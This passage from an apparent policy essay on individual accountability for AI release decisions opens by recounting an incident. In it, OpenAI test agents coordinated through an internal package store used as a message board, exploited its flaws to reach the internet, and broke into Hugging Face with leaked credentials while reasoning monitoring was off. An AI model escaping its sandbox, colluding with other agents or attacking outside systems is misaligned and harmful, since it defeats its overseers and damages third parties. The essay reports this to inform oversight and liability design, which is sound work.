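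The agents could install software through Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package store. According to OpenAI's technical report, they used it as a message board, then exploited unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and used them to break into Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July. METR, which evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and found that about 700 of them joined the attack. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

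People at OpenAI had several chances to prevent this:

| Date | What people did | How OpenAI identifies them |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Gave many agents the same Artifactory password and ran the tests without monitoring the agents' reasoning | Not at all |
| Late May | Saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | "An internal team" |
| 27 June | Traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it | "On-call response staff" |
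| 5–6 July | Found that agents had taken over Artifactory, and rebuilt it without grasping what the message board meant | "Leaders responsible for incident detection and response" |
| 7 July | Restarted the tests | Not at all |

Everyone named in the public record is a top executive. The German broadcaster DW reported Altman's announcement that "we had a significant security incident". Brockman avoided journalists' questions two days later, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and Pachocki explained why the new monitoring was off. All three were speaking for the company. An outsider can name Altman because of his post, but can't name anyone because of what they did.

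Outside investigators haven't filled the gap. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour, but the terms excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the earlier incidents in training. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not published the instructions its researchers gave the agents. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that California alleges OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted correspondence.

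### Many hands

When many officials contribute to a bad result, each can truthfully say that their own part was too small to cause it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. Blaming whoever is at the top ignores what that person knew, and blaming everyone equally is too lenient on those who did most. Thompson proposed judging each person separately and holding them responsible if their act or omission contributed to the result, unless they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

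Many people at OpenAI could plead ignorance. The team that saw the message board in May could not have known that agents would take over Artifactory in June, and the leaders who dealt with the takeover in July didn't understand the message board. If someone was at fault, it was probably whoever should have made sure that these warnings reached the same person, and it isn't clear that anyone had that job. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who decides whether to stop a run and who approves restarting it.

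The problem of many hands comes partly from how a company organises itself, which it can change in advance. Hundreds of people contribute to a model, but a law could still require one named person to approve each release, as in the statement of responsibilities drafted for firm A.

Companies might respond by handing the decision to a committee. In a five-to-nothing vote, every member can say the result would have been the same without them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected that defence in 1990. The managing directors of a company that made leather spray had decided unanimously not to recall it after customers developed breathing problems. The court held each director criminally responsible, even though none of them could have ordered a recall alone, because each had a duty to do what he could to obtain one. The same rule could make every member of a release committee answer for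 an approval unless the minutes record their objection.

### Founders with a majority of the votes

Dismissal is the simplest way to hold a chief executive to account, but founders may control the votes that decide who can dismiss them. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes on most matters through their special share. The share lapses only after the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

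Dario Amodei could still be dismissed, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trust has no say in daily management, so its power over a reckless chief executive is mainly to choose directors who would remove him. The founders also vote as a group. If most of them can't agree, the special share follows the public shareholders' vote, so a founder at fault would need his colleagues' support.

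The larger doubt is whether a board could make a dismissal last. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust, staff loyalty would matter there too.

Founders are also too rich for pay penalties to matter much. According to Lichtenberg, each Anthropic founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. At the 20 November closing price of $88.91, given in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), each stake was worth about $21 billion. The $17 million that firms A and B could together recover from our executive would be 0.08% of that. Even after giving away 80% of their shares, as the founders have pledged to do, each would have more than $4 billion.

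### Tracing the harm

Investigators could connect the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI because the agents ran on OpenAI's computers. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found in the agents' files, and found the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation. When customers use a model to do damage, investigators have to rely on account records that only the developer holds. If criminals run a downloaded copy of a model on their own machines, those records may not exist.

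Identifying the model doesn't settle who caused the harm. The agents needed flaws in another company's product, Artifactory, as well as flaws in Hugging Face's systems and passwords that Hugging Face users had exposed. The test they were given was also badly designed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A person can be legally liable for one of several causes, but it is hard to prove that her decision made a difference.

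Suppose criminals attack a hospital network with firm A's model and have a 10% chance of success. With another company's model they would have had a 6% chance. Firm A's model then accounts for

(10 − 6) / 10 = 40%

of the successful attacks. Running the skipped tests would have prevented only some of these. If the tests had an 80% chance of finding the weakness, and a fix would have worked 90% of the time, the share that our executive could have prevented is

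0.40 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 29%.

A claim for damages against her would probably fail even though she knowingly skipped the tests, because an American civil court normally asks whether the harm would more likely than not have been avoided if the defendant had acted properly. As other companies' models improve, the 6% rises and the case against her weakens further.

A regulator can avoid this calculation by punishing her for skipping the test rather than for the attack, as the Missouri court allowed after the Hyatt Regency collapse. The harm would then prompt the investigation and perhaps justify a heavier penalty, but the regulator would not have to prove she caused it. The drawback is that she could lose her career over an omission that made no difference.

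Decisions made after a release also affect who is to blame. In the 18 months between our executive's departure and the discovery of the harm, her successor at firm A chose to keep the model available. If she gave him a list showing the three missing tests and he didn't run them, he should answer for that, and she should still answer for approving the release without them. If he weakened a safeguard and the attackers got through because of it, the fault is mostly his. Investigators can tell these cases apart only if the company records each change to a model as a new decision with its own approver.

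METR has asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Those investigations would look at why the models misbehaved. Someone would also have to find out who could have stopped them, and companies will be much less eager to let outsiders do that.

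### Judging the decision after the harm

A legislature could avoid judging the decision by making the executive pay for any serious harm, however careful she had been. This works reasonably well for companies, which can insure themselves and spread the cost over many products, but badly for individuals. The executive can't pay for a $1 billion disaster, and if she ran every test and was unlucky, punishing her would teach others only that the job is risky.

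The alternative is to ask whether she took reasonable steps, the test that British regulators apply to senior managers. But whoever judges this already knows that the release ended badly, which distorts their judgement. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it ended. Those people rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, and mostly didn't notice that knowing it had influenced them.

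Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) tested how hindsight affects legal blame. They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said yes. Among others, who were told that the city had declined to pay and that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent, though the evidence about the risk was the same. Warning people about hindsight made no significant difference.

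Experts can also judge a decision more harshly when its outcome is worse. Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney (1991) gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of cases that had gone wrong. Some read that the patient's injury was temporary, and others read the same case with a permanent injury. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent cut the share who rated the care appropriate by 31 percentage points.

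OpenAI's accounts of the break-in differ over how much blame hindsight justifies. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in a blog post the same day that they "should have". OpenAI also says that the reasoning monitor it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. But it improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so this may be weak evidence of what a monitor would have caught in July.

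Specific rules can reduce the problem. Rachlinski, Chris Guthrie and Andrew Wistrich (2011) asked judges whether the police had had enough evidence for a search. Learning that the search had succeeded barely changed the judges' rulings, even though it raised their estimates of how likely success had been. They suggested that detailed case law on searches kept the rulings steady. A release rule can be just as specific. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Anyone can check later whether a responder did that, without guessing what he should have foreseen on 27 June.

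For questions that no rule settles, a regulator could mix the dated release file with several from releases that went well, then ask reviewers who haven't been told about the harm which approvals were careless. This would be inexpensive and would also show whether skipping three tests was unusual in the industry. It would work best for releases that never made the news, because reviewers might recognise a famous case.

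### What fear does to decisions

The bankers of 1870s New England took fewer risks when their own property was at stake. Evidence from medicine on how personal liability affects careful professionals is mixed. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan (1996) found that hospital spending on elderly American heart patients fell by 5% to 9% in states that limited malpractice liability, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) found that doctors in military hospitals spent about 5% less on active-duty patients, who couldn't sue, without worse results. Much of what doctors do out of fear of lawsuits therefore seems to be waste.

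Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) found that preventable hospital errors became more common after states capped malpractice damages. Fear of being sued apparently leads doctors to order needless tests but also hospitals to prevent some mistakes.

An executive who is penalized for approving a bad release but not for blocking a good one has a reason to block too many. Some people would welcome that caution, and extra testing of a frontier model is less likely to be wasted than a patient's fourth heart scan, because nobody yet knows which tests matter. But blocking a release can also do harm, for instance when the delayed model would have helped hospitals find security flaws before criminals exploited them.

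Concealment is a more serious risk, because investigators depend on what staff write down. Amy Edmondson (1996) found that better-led nursing units in American hospitals reported more medication errors, which she attributed to nurses there being less afraid to admit them. A company with few reported problems may therefore have staff who are afraid to report them.

The FAA set up a national reporting scheme after a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. NASA took over running the scheme in 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names before sharing reports. The FAA still records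 a violation that it discovers by other means, but it waives the penalty if the pilot reported it within ten days, the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years.

Protecting people who report their mistakes can greatly increase reporting. In 2001 Denmark gave air traffic controllers immunity for mistakes they reported promptly and made it an offence not to report them. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

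These schemes protect people who admit honest mistakes and leave regulators free to punish deliberate violations. An AI scheme could do the same. The staff who noticed the message board in late May, or who thought on 27 June that the run could continue, should be able to report what they saw and did without risking their careers. Someone who knowingly signs off a release without the required tests should get no protection. An outside body would need to run the scheme, since staff are unlikely to trust a promise of protection from a company whose managers they might embarrass.

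Companies can also become defensive. In a footnote, METR acknowledged that its findings might discourage AI developers from inviting outside investigators, and said this had affected some of its wording but not its conclusions. Companies would invite fewer investigators if the investigators' notes could end an executive's career, so a regulator that punishes individuals needs its own power to obtain records.

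### Scapegoats and empty chairs

The people closest to an accident are often the easiest to blame. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Crash investigators also criticised Uber, which had turned off the car's built-in emergency braking and cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people in Vasquez's position, who take the blame for a system they barely controlled.

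An official who wanted to blame one person at OpenAI quickly would start with the on-call staff of 27 June, because their advice is the only step in the published account that resembles one person's mistake. The people who chose to run the tests without monitoring made a more important decision, but there is no comparable public record of it.

Senior safety staff can become scapegoats too. Joe Sullivan was Uber's security chief when hackers stole data on 57 million people in 2016. Prosecutors charged him in 2020, when he was Cloudflare's security chief, and a jury convicted him in 2022 of hiding the breach from federal investigators. What he did was seriously wrong, but Uber's former chief executive, Travis Kalanick, had known that Uber paid the hackers and faced no charges. The judge who sentenced Sullivan asked why.

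Good candidates may then refuse such jobs. In a 2024 survey by BlackFog, a company that sells security software, 70% of security leaders said that cases like Sullivan's had worsened their opinion of the role. The survey measured annoyance more than refusals, but fear of liability can leave a post unfilled even when the actual risk is small. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner (2006) found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of listed American companies had paid damages or legal costs themselves.

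The best protection against scapegoating is to penalise only the person who had the power to stop the release. A safety officer who can only advise should answer for the honesty of her advice. If a company names someone too junior to refuse, the law should treat whoever made the decision as the approver.

### Six instruments and five questions

The table shows how the strongest existing form of each instrument would apply to an executive who moves from firm A to firm B.

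| Instrument | Does it name a person? | Does it survive departure? | Does it bind firm B? | Does it outlast the detection lag? | Who can trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred pay with malus | No, only whoever receives the pay | Yes, with a British-style buy-out rule | Yes, for the buy-out | Four years for most British bonuses | Firm A |
| Clawback | No, only whoever received the pay | Yes, if someone can collect | Yes, for the buy-out | Seven to ten years in British banking | Firm A; the SEC in some accounting cases |
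| Named responsibility | Yes | Yes | Barely; firm B may not pay her fine | Six years from when the regulator learns of the misconduct | A regulator |
| Employment records | Yes, if firm A files them on release day | Yes | It must read them but can still hire her | Six years in Britain; a whole career for pilots | Firm A, or a central register |
| Professional licence | Yes, if the law reserves the decision for licence holders | Yes | Yes, for licensed work | As long as she holds the licence | A licensing board |
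| Debarment | Yes | Yes | Yes | From about five years to no limit | A regulator or court |

Pay penalties fail on the first and last questions, which matter most after the Hugging Face break-in, because they work only if the company knows who decided and is willing to act. Debarment does best on the other questions, but a regulator can't bar someone until it knows who she is and what she did. Records and named responsibility supply that information. A licence adds little to debarment and would require an agreed examination, which AI doesn't have.

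### A combination for firm A

A law would mostly close the gaps if it required Firm A to name one person with the power to refuse a release and to file a dated record of each decision with a regulator. The regulator would also have to be able to fine that person for knowingly or carelessly skipping required tests, bar her from release decisions at any company, and inspect a random sample of releases.

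Under the assumptions used in the earlier calculations, skipping the tests earns her $1 million and adds a 10% chance of harm, with a 70% chance that any such harm is discovered in time. A fine would cost her up to $3 million, a five-year bar $10 million, and a clawback of her vested pay and her buy-out another $16 million.

| Combination | Cost to her if the case succeeds | Chance that the skipped tests come to light | Expected loss if every case succeeds | Share of cases that must succeed to match the $1m reward |
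|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record, named person and fine | $3m | 7% | $0.21m | Impossible |
| The same, with a five-year bar | $13m | 7% | $0.91m | Impossible |
| The same, with inspection of one release in 20 | $13m | 11.65% | $1.51m | 66% |
| The same, with clawback for seven years | $29m | 11.65% | $3.38m | 30% |

The 11.65% is the chance that an inspection or a discovered harm exposes her, 1 − (0.95 × 0.93), assuming inspectors always notice missing tests. Inspections add this much deterrence here because they don't depend on anyone tracing an attack to the model. Clawback halves the success rate the regulator needs, but it is the hardest penalty to collect.

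Firm B would read her file in month 12, and in month 30 the regulator could suspend her from release decisions without firm A's help. If the harm appeared only in month 66, an inspector might have found the missing tests long before then.

The paperwork would be cheap. The FCA's estimate of what its reforms would save implies that its whole regime for senior managers and certified staff costs about £434 million a year, or roughly £3,100 per certified person. At ten times that rate, covering 300 people at AI companies would cost less than £10 million a year, not counting the regulator's own staff.

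The other drawbacks are harder to quantify. A regulator would have to compete for technical experts with AI companies that can pay far more. Some useful models would come out later. Some people would avoid writing frank warnings unless the reporting scheme worked. The regulator would occasionally bar someone and then fail to prove its case, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did with David Geisen.

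The combination also does not cover foreign developers that publish their models' weights. A founder worth $21 billion would ignore the fine and the clawback, so deterring him would depend on whether the regulator was willing to bar him.
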